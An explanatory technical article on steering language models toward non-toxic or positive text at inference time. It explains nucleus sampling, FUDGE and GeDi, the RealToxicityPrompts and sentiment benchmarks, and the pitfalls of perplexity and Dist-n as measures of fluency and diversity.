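# Steering language models away from toxicity and toward positive sentiment: the trade-off between control, fluency and diversity

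## How text is steered and how the result is scored

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It continues a user's opening text, or prompt, by drawing one word after another from these probabilities. Such models learn from large collections of web text, so they also reproduce the insults and slurs in it, sometimes after a harmless prompt. Developers can respond by training the model further on cleaner text. Inference-time control avoids the expense of further training by keeping the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) fixed and changing only the procedure that generates the text. One model can then serve several purposes, and users can adjust the strength of the control.

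Most of the classic experiments steer text toward one of two attributes, non-toxicity or positive sentiment. A system that completed every prompt with "and it was a lovely day" would score well on both and produce grammatical text, but it would be useless. Experimenters therefore also score whether the steered text is still fluent and varied. Stronger steering tends to reduce fluency or diversity, and the size of the measured reduction depends a good deal on how the scores are calculated.

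### From logits to a sampled word

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. The program samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

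Suppose the text so far is "The service was" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens: "awful" with a logit of 2, "fine" with 1 and "purple" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that fit as poorly as "purple". Each is very unlikely, but together they are likely enough that sampling occasionally picks one, and the text then loses coherence. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) attributed the incoherence of text sampled from the full distribution to this "unreliable tail". Searching for the most probable text instead also worked poorly. With GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model that is also the base model in most of the steering experiments, the search produced the name of one Mexican university over and over.

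Their remedy was nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest set of tokens $V^{(p)}$ whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen number $p$,

$$\sum_{v \in V^{(p)}} P(v \mid x_{<t}) \ge p,$$

discards all other tokens, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. With $p = 0.9$ in the toy example, "awful" and "fine" together reach 91%, so "purple" drops out and the other two rise to 73% and 27%. The set grows where many continuations are plausible and shrinks where one is nearly certain. A fixed cutoff, such as the 40 likeliest tokens, cannot adapt in this way.

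Nucleus sampling began as a heuristic. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later partly explained why it works in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of language, which the model only approximates.

### Where a control method can step in

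Formally, steering aims at the distribution of texts $x$ given an attribute $a$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(a \mid x)\, p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the base model and $p(a \mid x)$ is a steering classifier that estimates how likely a text is to have the attribute. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used this formula to combine an untouched GPT-2 with a very small classifier. Nobody can compute the product over all possible texts, so every method approximates it, and methods differ in where they intervene.

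At each step, Dathathri and colleagues' system, PPLM, nudges the model's internal representation of the preceding text in the direction that raises the classifier's score. The model then computes its logits from the changed representation. More recent methods for steering activations also act inside the network, but most are simpler.

Other methods reweight the model's output without changing its internals. In the toy example, a method for producing positive text might subtract 2 from the logit of "awful". That multiplies its odds against each other token by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, and the new probabilities are 21% for "awful", 58% for "fine" and 21% for "purple". The probability of "purple" more than doubles, although the method did nothing to favor it. Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ would now include it, because the other two tokens no longer reach 90% between them. Steering can damage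 fluency in this way because the probability taken from an unwanted token goes to all the others, including implausible ones. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) guards against this by using the base model alone to select the nucleus, and only then adjusting the logits of the tokens in it. In the example, "purple" stays out, and "fine" ends up at 73%. FUDGE and GeDi, from the same period, also reweight next-token probabilities.

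All of these methods write from left to right and cannot change a token once it is written. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduced MuCoLa, which can. It starts from a whole passage of random tokens and repeatedly revises every position, searching for a passage that is probable under the base model and meets a threshold on the classifier's score.

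The crudest method is to generate several complete texts and keep the one the classifier scores highest. In Dathathri and colleagues' sentiment experiment, ranking unsteered samples this way raised the share that human judges found to have the right sentiment from 19.3% to 41.5%. Steering the internal representations did about as well (39.6%), and combining the two reached 73.7%.

### The two standard tasks

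For toxicity, nearly everyone uses prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). To build the dataset, the researchers took sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked on Reddit, and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a conversation. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, though the classifier has errors and biases. Toxic sentences are rare online, so the researchers drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all. They split each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long on average, as the prompt. They counted a prompt as toxic if its own score exceeded 0.5, which left about 77,000 non-toxic prompts.

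Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts at random, and later work has largely followed their procedure. Each system generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt, or 250,000 in total, usually by nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$. The procedure simulates a user who types something innocent and gets abuse back.

The sentiment task comes in two versions that differ greatly in size. Liu and colleagues collected 100,000 sentence openings of 4 to 10 tokens from OpenWebText, let GPT-2 Large write 25 continuations of each, and ran a sentiment classifier over the results. From these they built three sets:

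- 5,000 neutral prompts, for which 12 or 13 of the 25 continuations were positive;
- 2,500 negative prompts, for which none was;
- 2,500 positive prompts, for which 24 or 25 were.

Negative prompts are the hard case for steering toward positive text. The unsteered model scores 50.02% positive on the neutral set and 0.00% on the negative set because of how the sets were built. Fresh samples for the negative prompts would presumably include a few positive ones even without steering, so a small part of any improvement over 0.00% would not come from steering.

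The smaller version uses the 15 prompts of Dathathri and colleagues, stock openings such as "The chicken", "The lake" and "Once upon a time". Kumar and colleagues generated 20 continuations per prompt at each of three lengths (12, 20 and 50 tokens), so each score for one length is based on 300 texts. For a share near 50%, the sampling error alone is about 3 percentage points either way, and 15 prompts cover little of what people write. Gaps of a few points between systems on this task are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

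### Scoring the attribute

A classifier that took no part in generating the text has to score it. Otherwise, a method could score well merely by exploiting the quirks of its own steering classifier. The sentiment score is the percentage of continuations that this external classifier labels positive, averaged over prompts.

For toxicity, Gehman and colleagues introduced two measures, both concerned with the worst of the 25 continuations and not with the typical one. Let $s_{ij}$ be the toxicity score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and let $N$ be the number of prompts. Then

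$$\text{average maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{1 \le j \le 25} s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\, i : \max_{1 \le j \le 25} s_{ij} \ge 0.5 \,\}$$

where # counts the prompts that meet the condition. Unsteered GPT-2 Large scores 0.527 and 0.520 on the 10,000 prompts. It would be easy to read the second figure as "half of what the model writes is toxic", which is far from true. Suppose every continuation independently had a 3% chance of being toxic. The chance that all 25 are clean is $0.97^{25} \approx 0.47$, so about 53% of prompts would yield at least one toxic text. A rate of 3% per text is enough to produce roughly the published figure.

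*RealToxicityPrompts* contains 327 prompts that drew at least one severely toxic text (a score of 0.9) from every model tested, including those its creators had tried to detoxify. Some of these prompts were toxic themselves, while others looked innocent but ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". *GLaM* (2021), which presents a large language model of that name, reports that the toxicity of continuations closely follows that of the prompt.

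The average rate of toxic continuations doesn't determine the toxicity probability, because the rate can vary between prompts. If a tenth of prompts had a 30% chance of producing a toxic text at each draw and the rest had none, the average rate would still be 3%, but the toxicity probability would be only about 10%. For a given average, the toxicity probability is highest when every prompt has the same rate. A toxicity probability of 0.52 therefore implies that at least 2.9% of the continuations are toxic, and probably more.

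Both measures also depend on how many texts are generated per prompt. If each text has a 3% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability is 26% with 10 texts and 53% with 25. Unequal numbers of texts have probably distorted at least one comparison. Gehman and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 0.17 for PPLM on non-toxic prompts, against 0.48 for unsteered GPT-2, but PPLM was so slow that they generated only 10 texts per prompt with it and 25 with the other methods. When Liu and colleagues generated 25 with both, using a larger base model, PPLM scored 0.518 and the unsteered model 0.520. The change of model and settings may explain some of the difference between the two studies, but the number of texts could explain a good part of it.

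### Scoring fluency

Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. For a continuation $y$ of $T$ tokens after a prompt $x$,

$$\text{perplexity}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $q$ is a separate scoring model, usually GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of the base model. A perplexity of 25 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a pick from 25 equally likely options. Garbled text scores high, and researchers often mark the column "lower is better".

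That label is wrong at the low end. Holtzman and colleagues compared ways of sampling from GPT-2 Large with human writing, this time scoring perplexity with the generating model itself:

| Source of text | Perplexity | Similarity among outputs (Self-BLEU) | Outputs stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% |
| Always the likeliest token | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% |
| 40 likeliest tokens | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.78% |
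| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% |
| Full distribution | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% |

The method with a perplexity of 1.50 scores about eight times better than human text by that measure, but nearly three quarters of its outputs end in a loop. The model gives a repeated phrase a higher probability with each repetition, so a loop becomes easier to predict the longer it runs. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, which keeps human text away from the most probable wording. They conclude that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text.

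Steering aims to change one attribute of the text and leave the rest alone, so the natural reference point is unsteered text from the same base model. Kumar and colleagues accordingly rank systems by how far the perplexity of their output is from that of unsteered GPT-2. Even an ideal method might change perplexity slightly, because positive text may not be exactly as predictable as negative text. Small differences therefore mean little, but a large difference in either direction is a warning that steering may have changed more than the intended attribute.

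Published perplexities are usually averages over texts, so a few texts with very high perplexity can dominate them. If 99 texts score 25 and one scores 5,000, the average is about 75. Liu and colleagues traced PPLM's high perplexity on their sentiment prompts to occasional failures of this kind. An average of 75 may therefore describe a system whose text is always slightly odd or one whose text is usually fine but occasionally breaks down, and users would experience the two very differently.

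Kumar and colleagues add a grammaticality score from a classifier trained on CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which contains sentences labeled as acceptable English or not:

$$\text{CoLA score} = \frac{\text{number of outputs judged grammatical}}{\text{number of outputs}}$$

The classifier classifies 88.3% of unsteered GPT-2 Large's outputs as grammatical on the toxicity prompts and 78.7% on the 15 sentiment prompts at 20 tokens. Some of the shortfall presumably comes from texts that the length limit cuts off mid-sentence. Scores with the same name can be calculated differently. A copy of FUDGE's evaluation script on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting verdicts. If every output has a 60% probability of being grammatical, counting gives a score of 100% and averaging gives 60%.

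### Scoring diversity

Worry about dull output is older than these systems. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, observed that dialogue models tended to answer "I don't know" to almost anything. Later researchers credit them with the usual measure of diversity:

$$\text{Dist-}n = \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-word sequences in the outputs}}{\text{total number of words in the outputs}}$$

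The three invented outputs "the food was very good", "the food was really good" and "the staff was very good" contain 15 words, of which 7 are distinct (the, food, was, very, good, really, staff), so Dist-1 is 7/15, or 0.47. Dist-2 and Dist-3 count the distinct two-word and three-word sequences within the outputs and also divide by the 15 words. There are 8 distinct two-word sequences and 7 distinct three-word sequences, so Dist-2 is 8/15, or 0.53, and Dist-3 is 7/15, or 0.47.

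The denominator is the number of words and not the number of sequences, and this has an awkward consequence. A five-word text contains only three three-word sequences, so Dist-3 in the example could never have exceeded 9/15 = 0.60. In general a text of length $L$ holds $L - 2$ of them, and the ceiling is $(L-2)/L$: 10/12 = 0.83 at 12 tokens, 18/20 = 0.90 at 20, and 48/50 = 0.96 at 50. Kumar and colleagues' scores for unsteered GPT-2 on the 15 sentiment prompts sit just below these ceilings:

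| Length in tokens | Dist-1 | Dist-3 | Ceiling for Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Dist-1 and Dist-3 scores are not comparable across text lengths. Dist-3 rises at 50 tokens almost entirely because the maximum possible score rises, not because the text is more varied. Dist-1 falls because a longer text reuses words like "the" and "was" more often.

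Small drops in Dist-3 near its ceiling also reflect large relative increases in repetition. Twenty continuations of 20 tokens contain 400 tokens and 360 three-token sequences. A Dist-3 of 0.88 corresponds to 352 distinct sequences and 8 repeats, while 0.84 corresponds to 336 distinct sequences and 24 repeats. A drop of 0.04 here means three times as many repeats.

These ceilings are approximate because some scripts, such as FUDGE's, split text at spaces and so count words instead of tokens. Twenty tokens may make only 16 words, with a ceiling of 0.875. Pooling more texts also lowers the score, because the texts repeat one another more often. Liu and colleagues compute Dist-n over the 25 continuations of each prompt and average the results, whereas the FUDGE script pools all outputs for a topic. Dathathri and colleagues note that one of their baselines had higher Dist scores because they took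 fewer samples from it.

*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) proposes correcting for length by dividing the number of distinct tokens by the expected number. The corrected score agreed better with human judgments of diversity, but according to its Hugging Face page, it still declined for longer texts in Twitter data. The steering papers discussed here use the original version.

A high Dist score doesn't prove that text is good, because nonsense is also very diverse. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, sampling from the full distribution once produced "umidauda", apparently as the name of a bird species. Dist-1 would count it as a new word, and Dist-2 and Dist-3 would count the sequences containing it as new. Dathathri and colleagues' sentiment comparison included a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had retrained for positivity. It had the highest Dist scores in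 the table (0.54, 0.91 and 0.94, against 0.37, 0.75 and 0.86 for plain GPT-2) and also by far the highest perplexity, 217 against 42. A smaller pool of samples may have raised its Dist scores, but human raters also found it less fluent than plain GPT-2. When Dist scores and perplexity rise together, the text is probably becoming less coherent.

Finally, Dist-n does not distinguish repetition within an output from repetition across outputs. One system might write "the food was very good" as each of its three outputs, while another writes "good" five times in its first output, "fine" five times in its second and "great" five times in its third. Both have a Dist-3 of 3/15 = 0.20, but someone who read a single output from each would see a problem only with the second system.

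Holtzman and colleagues measured variety across outputs and repetition within an output separately, as their table above shows. Self-BLEU measures how much each output overlaps with all the others, and the loop column counts outputs that end with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens makes outputs noticeably more alike than human texts are (0.39 against 0.31) but produces hardly any loops. Dathathri and colleagues used Dist-n for both purposes, across samples to measure variety and within a single passage to filter out repetitive ones. They needed the filter because strong steering could make the text repetitive. One PPLM passage about potatoes, strongly steered toward science, ended up repeating the word "science" for many lines.

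## FUDGE: a classifier that predicts how a text will turn out

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) scores each candidate word by how the whole text is likely to turn out if that word comes next. The name stands for Future Discriminators for Generation, and a discriminator is a classifier. By contrast, a method that lowers the logit of "awful" scores each word by itself, so it gives no guidance on a word like "not", which can begin either praise ("not bad at all") or a complaint.

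### From Bayes' rule to the next token

To write texts that have attribute $a$, a program needs the probability of each next token $x_i$ given the text so far and given that the finished text will have the attribute. Bayes' rule expresses this as

$$P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) = \frac{P(a \mid x_{<i}, x_i)\; P(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{P(a \mid x_{<i})}$$

The base model supplies the second factor of the numerator. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it drops out when the program rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. What remains is $P(a \mid x_{<i}, x_i)$, the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if $x_i$ comes next. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, write this chance out as a sum over every possible ending:

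$$P(a \mid x_{\le i}) = \sum_{x_{>i}} P(a \mid x_{\le i}, x_{>i})\; P(x_{>i} \mid x_{\le i})$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 19 tokens still to write, the sum has about $10^{89}$ terms, so FUDGE uses a small steering classifier to estimate its value from the unfinished text.

Suppose the text so far is "The service was", the goal is positive sentiment, and there are three candidates (all numbers invented):

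| Candidate | Base model | Chance of a positive text | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 7% |
| fine | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 70% |
| not | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 23% |

The products add up to 0.345, the denominator of the formula. This is the estimated chance that the base model would finish the text positively without steering. A token gains probability if its own chance of a positive ending is above this average and loses probability if it is below. "Not" gains a little, from 20% to 23%, because enough of its possible endings are positive to put it above the average.

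Only the ratios between the classifier's estimates matter. If a less certain classifier gave the three candidates 0.30, 0.40 and 0.35, "awful" would still lead with 44%, against 35% for "fine". A classifier whose estimates are close together steers weakly, even though the formula is exact. Yang and Klein note that multiplying the classifier's output logits by a constant would strengthen the control, but they chose not to because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

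### Training on every prefix

An ordinary sentiment classifier is trained only on finished reviews, while FUDGE's classifier is also trained on fragments like "The service was". In an example from the instructions in Yang and Klein's code repository, the positive review "This movie is great!" yields the training pairs ("This", positive), ("This movie", positive), ("This movie is", positive) and so on.

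These labels are useful together, even though nothing about "This movie" is positive, because the same two words also begin negative reviews. If 60 of the 100 training reviews that start with "This movie" are positive, the prediction with the smallest error is 0.60, which is the kind of estimate the formula requires.

This training lets FUDGE account for words it has not yet generated. One of Yang and Klein's tasks was to complete rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ended in "fear", FUDGE wrote "pretty" at the eighth and ninth syllables, which left one syllable for "clear". A method based only on the next word could have written "clear" too early and fallen short of the required ten syllables.

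The 60 out of 100 describes how the training texts turn out, but the formula requires the proportion for texts the base model would write. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) treats steering as a reinforcement learning problem and proves that a FUDGE classifier can solve it if its training texts come from the base model. Yang and Klein met this condition for two of their three tasks by training on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 Medium. Training on movie reviews and then steering GPT-2's sentences about lakes and chickens does not meet it.

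### Two cuts to the list of candidates

Running the classifier on all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens at every step would be slow, so FUDGE scores only the 200 most likely under the base model and discards the rest. This also removes most of the implausible tokens that steering might otherwise promote, but it rules out any suitable token outside the 200. The exact number seems to matter little. With 100, 200 and 400 candidates, Yang and Klein's score for staying on topic was 0.54, 0.59 and 0.61, and Dist-3 was 0.91 each time. Later systems tried other ways to avoid the slowdown. According to *ECO Decoding* (2025), Director gives the language model a second output layer that scores the whole vocabulary at once.

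Yang and Klein narrowed the candidate tokens a second time after the multiplication. For poetry and topic control, they sampled from only the 10 tokens with the highest adjusted probabilities, and for formality they always chose the highest. The derivation doesn't require this step. It is a decoding setting that users can change, like the $p$ of nucleus sampling.

### Poetry, topic and formality

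The original experiments covered three tasks: completing couplets, keeping a text on a given topic, and making translations from Spanish more formal. The topic results are the most useful here, because Yang and Klein varied the control strength. They set it with a number λ, roughly the count of topic words that ought to appear. They then counted how many related words, kept out of the steering list, turned up in each text:

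| Setting | Related words per text | Perplexity | Grammaticality | Dist-1 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unsteered | 0.22 | 37.1 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| FUDGE, λ = 2 | 0.49 | 38.6 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| FUDGE, λ = 4 | 0.59 | 40.7 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| FUDGE, λ = 8 | 0.76 | 56.5 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Stronger steering raised perplexity but barely changed diversity, and at λ = 8 it also lowered grammaticality. In the main experiments, which used λ = 4, human raters judged 78% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 16% of the unsteered model's. They also rated FUDGE's texts slightly more fluent (4.30 versus 4.11 out of 5).

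Fluency fell more in the couplet task. FUDGE met all three requirements (meter, rhyme and a sentence ending) for 44% of Shakespeare's first lines, while unsteered GPT-2 met them for none. Perplexity rose from 44.3 to 70.9, and Dist-1 from 0.35 to 0.40. Yang and Klein suggest that the difficult constraint forced the system to use less likely words.

Control was weakest for formality, the only task whose classifier was trained on human-written sentences instead of the base model's output. With a translation model already adapted to the test conversations, FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48. This is only weak support for the result about training data, because a translation must also keep the meaning of the original, which limits any kind of steering.

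### The toxicity and sentiment scores

Yang and Klein tested neither toxicity nor sentiment. The figures usually quoted for FUDGE on these tasks come from Kumar and colleagues, who ran it on GPT-2 Large as a baseline for MuCoLa. For sentiment they trained its classifier on SST-2, a set of movie reviews with about 4,000 examples per class. They scored the output with three external classifiers, trained respectively on SST-2, on Yelp reviews and on 15 different datasets. The sentiment figures below are for continuations of 20 tokens:

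| Measure | GPT-2, toxicity task | FUDGE, toxicity task | GPT-2, sentiment task | FUDGE, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability | 0.520 | 0.371 | | |
| Positive (SST-2 / Yelp / 15 datasets) | | | 46.7% / 47.7% / 61.3% | 67.6% / 63.0% / 79.3% |
| Perplexity | 25.45 | 12.97 | 38.6 | 10.3 |
| CoLA score | 88.3% | 88.5% | 78.7% | 94.0% |
| Dist-1 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Dist-3 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

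FUDGE has a real but weak effect on the text. More than a third of prompts still produce at least one toxic continuation. If every prompt carried the same risk, steering would have cut the share of toxic continuations from 2.9% to 1.8%. FUDGE raises the share of positive texts by 15 to 21 percentage points, depending on the classifier, but roughly a fifth to a third of its texts are still not positive. Several other systems in the same experiment produce positive texts more than 90% of the time.

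If the classifier's estimates were exact, Bayes' rule implies that nearly all the texts would have the attribute, so the shortfall must come mainly from errors in the estimates. After "The lake" and a few more words, a classifier trained on movie reviews has little evidence of sentiment, so its estimates for the candidates are probably similar and barely change their probabilities. By the time the sentiment is obvious, FUDGE has already written the words that determine it and cannot revise them. Weng and colleagues argue more generally that judging an unfinished text well requires implicit knowledge of how it is likely to continue, which is difficult to train reliably.

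More data of the same type did not help much. Kumar and colleagues also trained the classifier on Yelp reviews, with about 280,000 examples per class, 70 times as many as before. The three external classifiers then labeled 71.0%, 70.0% and 79.3% of the texts as positive. The largest gain, 7 points, was on the external classifier that had also been trained on Yelp reviews.

FUDGE's grammaticality looks excellent, but its perplexity is a warning sign because it is so far below the unsteered model's. It fell by half on one task and by almost three quarters on the other. This drop looks excellent only if lower perplexity is taken to be better, and Kumar and colleagues warn in a footnote that very low perplexity indicates repetition and the use of only frequent words.

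The Dist scores suggest that frequent words are the larger part of the problem. On the toxicity task, the 25 continuations of a prompt contain about 290 distinct tokens without steering and 235 with FUDGE, about a fifth fewer. Dist-3 falls much less, so FUDGE mostly combines fewer words in different ways. When text gets stuck in a loop, Dist-3 falls sharply. Yang and Klein compared FUDGE with a crude method that adds a fixed bonus to the logit of every topic word. Doubling the bonus from 4 to 8 lowered perplexity from 34.7 to 14.5, but it also lowered Dist-3 from 0.86 to 0.12 and grammaticality from 0.79 to 0.47. One of this method's texts about politics consists largely of the word "imports". In Kumar and colleagues' runs, FUDGE's texts are grammatical and reasonably varied in their phrasing, but plainer than GPT-2's unsteered text.

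### Is the method or the decoding setting responsible?

Steering raised perplexity by a tenth at λ = 4 and left Dist-1 almost unchanged in Yang and Klein's topic experiment, where FUDGE and the unsteered model both sampled from the 10 most likely tokens. Kumar and colleagues found that both measures fell steeply. The two studies used different tasks, base models and scoring models, but the second cut seems the most likely reason for such a large difference.

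Kumar and colleagues write that they used "recommended hyperparameters" for each baseline. For FUDGE, the published commands for topic control keep 200 candidates before the classifier and 10 after it. But their GPT-2 row for toxicity exactly matches the one that Liu and colleagues had published a year earlier, and Liu and colleagues used nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$. So the toxicity comparison is probably between FUDGE sampling from 10 candidates per step and GPT-2 sampling from a nucleus that often holds many more. Sampling from fewer candidates can produce the pattern in the table even without steering. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens gave about half the perplexity of nucleus sampling.

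The consistency of FUDGE's perplexity supports the same conclusion. For sentiment, it stays between 8.3 and 11.8 across three text lengths and two training sets, and for toxicity it is 12.97. The unsteered model ranges from 25 to 55 over the same tasks. A decoding setting common to all seven runs would explain this consistency more easily than what the separate classifiers learned.

Greedy decoding and a low temperature could also make text more predictable. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, as in the formality task. It can't be the explanation here, because it would produce the same continuation every time, and 25 identical texts of 20 tokens have a Dist-1 of at most 20/500, or 0.04. FUDGE scored 0.47. The program divides all logits by the temperature before the softmax, so values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely. Yang and Klein's published commands do not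 set a temperature, so Kumar and colleagues would have had to add a low one themselves.

Running GPT-2 Large with the same 10-token cut and no classifier would show whether the cut caused the low diversity. If that run also had a perplexity near 13 and a Dist-1 near 0.47, the cut would account for the whole loss of diversity. The cut might also account for part of the drop in toxicity, since a slur is seldom among the 10 most likely words after a harmless prompt. Until someone runs this comparison, the low diversity is better treated as a property of these particular runs than as an effect of steering with FUDGE. The cut is less likely to explain the weak control, because FUDGE applies it after the classifier has reordered the candidates, so it tends to remove the ones the classifier disfavors.

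Later comparisons have reused these figures, not always reliably. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) repeats FUDGE's toxicity probability of 0.371 and perplexity of 12.97, but lists its average maximum toxicity as 0.302. This is probably a copying error, since Kumar and colleagues reported 0.437 for FUDGE and 0.302 for DExperts. The same table lists unsteered GPT-2's toxicity probability as 0.254 instead of 0.520. Compared with that lower baseline, FUDGE appears to increase toxicity, although it reduced toxicity in the experiment that produced the 0.371 figure.

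## GeDi: scoring every next token with a class-conditional model

FUDGE's classifier must reread the text for each candidate word, which limits it to 200 candidates. GeDi, short for Generative Discriminator, scores the whole vocabulary by running a second language model twice. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2021) reports strong control with almost no loss of fluency. Other researchers have also found strong control, but often with a greater loss of fluency. GeDi remains a common point of comparison, most recently in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026).

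### Two predictions from one model

The second model is a class-conditional language model, which is an ordinary language model trained on texts that each start with a class label, such as "positive" or "negative". Its next-word predictions therefore depend on which label comes first.

Generating directly from such a model works poorly outside its training domain. When Krause and colleagues trained one on movie reviews and gave it the openings of book chapters, human annotators found that 61% of its continuations resembled movie reviews. GeDi uses the model only to compare the two classes, while a separate base model writes the text. In Krause and colleagues' toy example, the text so far is "The party was":

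| Candidate | Probability after "positive" | Probability after "negative" | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| awful | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| okay | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| cinematic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The probability of a class is the text's probability under that class's label divided by the sum of its probabilities under both labels, which is Bayes' rule for equally common classes. "Cinematic" is a likely word under both labels only because the model learned from movie reviews, and the division cancels this bias. Fewer than 5% of the texts generated with GeDi resembled movie reviews. A language model produces probabilities for its whole vocabulary in one pass, so two passes, one per label, give a class probability for every possible next token.

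In a longer text, the earlier tokens count as well. For the desired class $c$ and its opposite $\bar{c}$, the formula is

$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{1/t}}{P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{1/t} + P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid \bar{c})^{1/t}}$$

where $P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c)$ is the product of the class-conditional model's probabilities for all $t$ tokens so far, including the candidate.

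The exponent $1/t$ normalizes for length. If the first 19 tokens are 10,000 times more likely under "positive" than under "negative", then without normalization "amazing" would get a class probability of 99.999% and "awful" 99.9%, which hardly distinguishes them. With normalization, they get 64% and 59%.

Normalization also weakens the evidence from each new token as the text gets longer. "Amazing" and "awful" get 0.9 and 0.1 as the first generated token, but 0.53 and 0.47 as the twentieth, after neutral text. The first version of *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) multiplied the exponent by a learned constant. This changes the strength of the evidence at every position but still leaves early tokens with far more influence than late ones.

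### The exponent ω

GeDi multiplies the base model's probability by the class probability raised to a power:

$$P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto P_{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

At ω = 1 this is the formula FUDGE uses. Liu and colleagues set ω to 30 in the comparison that most later work relies on. If two tokens have class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, their ratio is 1.125 at ω = 1, which barely affects the choice between them, but $1.125^{30}$, or about 34, at ω = 30. The ratio grows much faster when the gap is wider. If "amazing" has a class probability of 0.9 and "okay" has 0.5, it rises from 1.8 to about 45 million.

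Such a large exponent makes some sense late in a text. At the twentieth token, ω = 30 turns the diluted probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47 into a preference of about 27 to 1, which is strong but not absolute. At the first token, however, the same exponent favors "amazing" over "awful" by a factor of about $10^{28}$, which practically dictates the choice.

The weighting does the most damage with neutral words. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a positive text that begins "The painting". The class-conditional model assigns "good" a probability of 0.10 under "positive" and 0.01 under "negative", and "of" 0.03 and 0.05. The probability of the positive class is therefore 0.909 for "good" and 0.375 for "of". At ω = 30, the weighting favors "good" over "of" by a factor of more than 300 billion. The base model would strongly prefer "of", but hardly by that much. The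 paper calls the sharp drop in fluency beyond a critical control strength "Attribute Collapse".

### The filter and the repetition penalty

After reweighting, GeDi removes some tokens altogether. It sorts the vocabulary by class probability and keeps the smallest set $V_m$ from the top of the list for which

$$\sum_{v \in V_m} P_w(v \mid x_{<t}, c) \ge 1 - \rho$$

Nucleus sampling works similarly but ranks tokens by how likely they are to come next. GeDi's filter can therefore discard a very likely token because its class probability is low. The 2020 version kept every token whose class probability exceeded a second threshold, τ, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.8.

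The filter accounts for much of the control. Krause and colleagues tested each step separately, adjusting the settings to keep perplexity about equal. For sentiment, the filter alone produced the intended sentiment in 95% of texts, weighting alone in 86% (even with ω at 600) and both together in 96%. Weighting mattered more for toxicity: 24% of texts were toxic with the filter alone, 13% with weighting alone and 8% with both. The value of ω alone is therefore a poor measure of how strongly GeDi steers the text.

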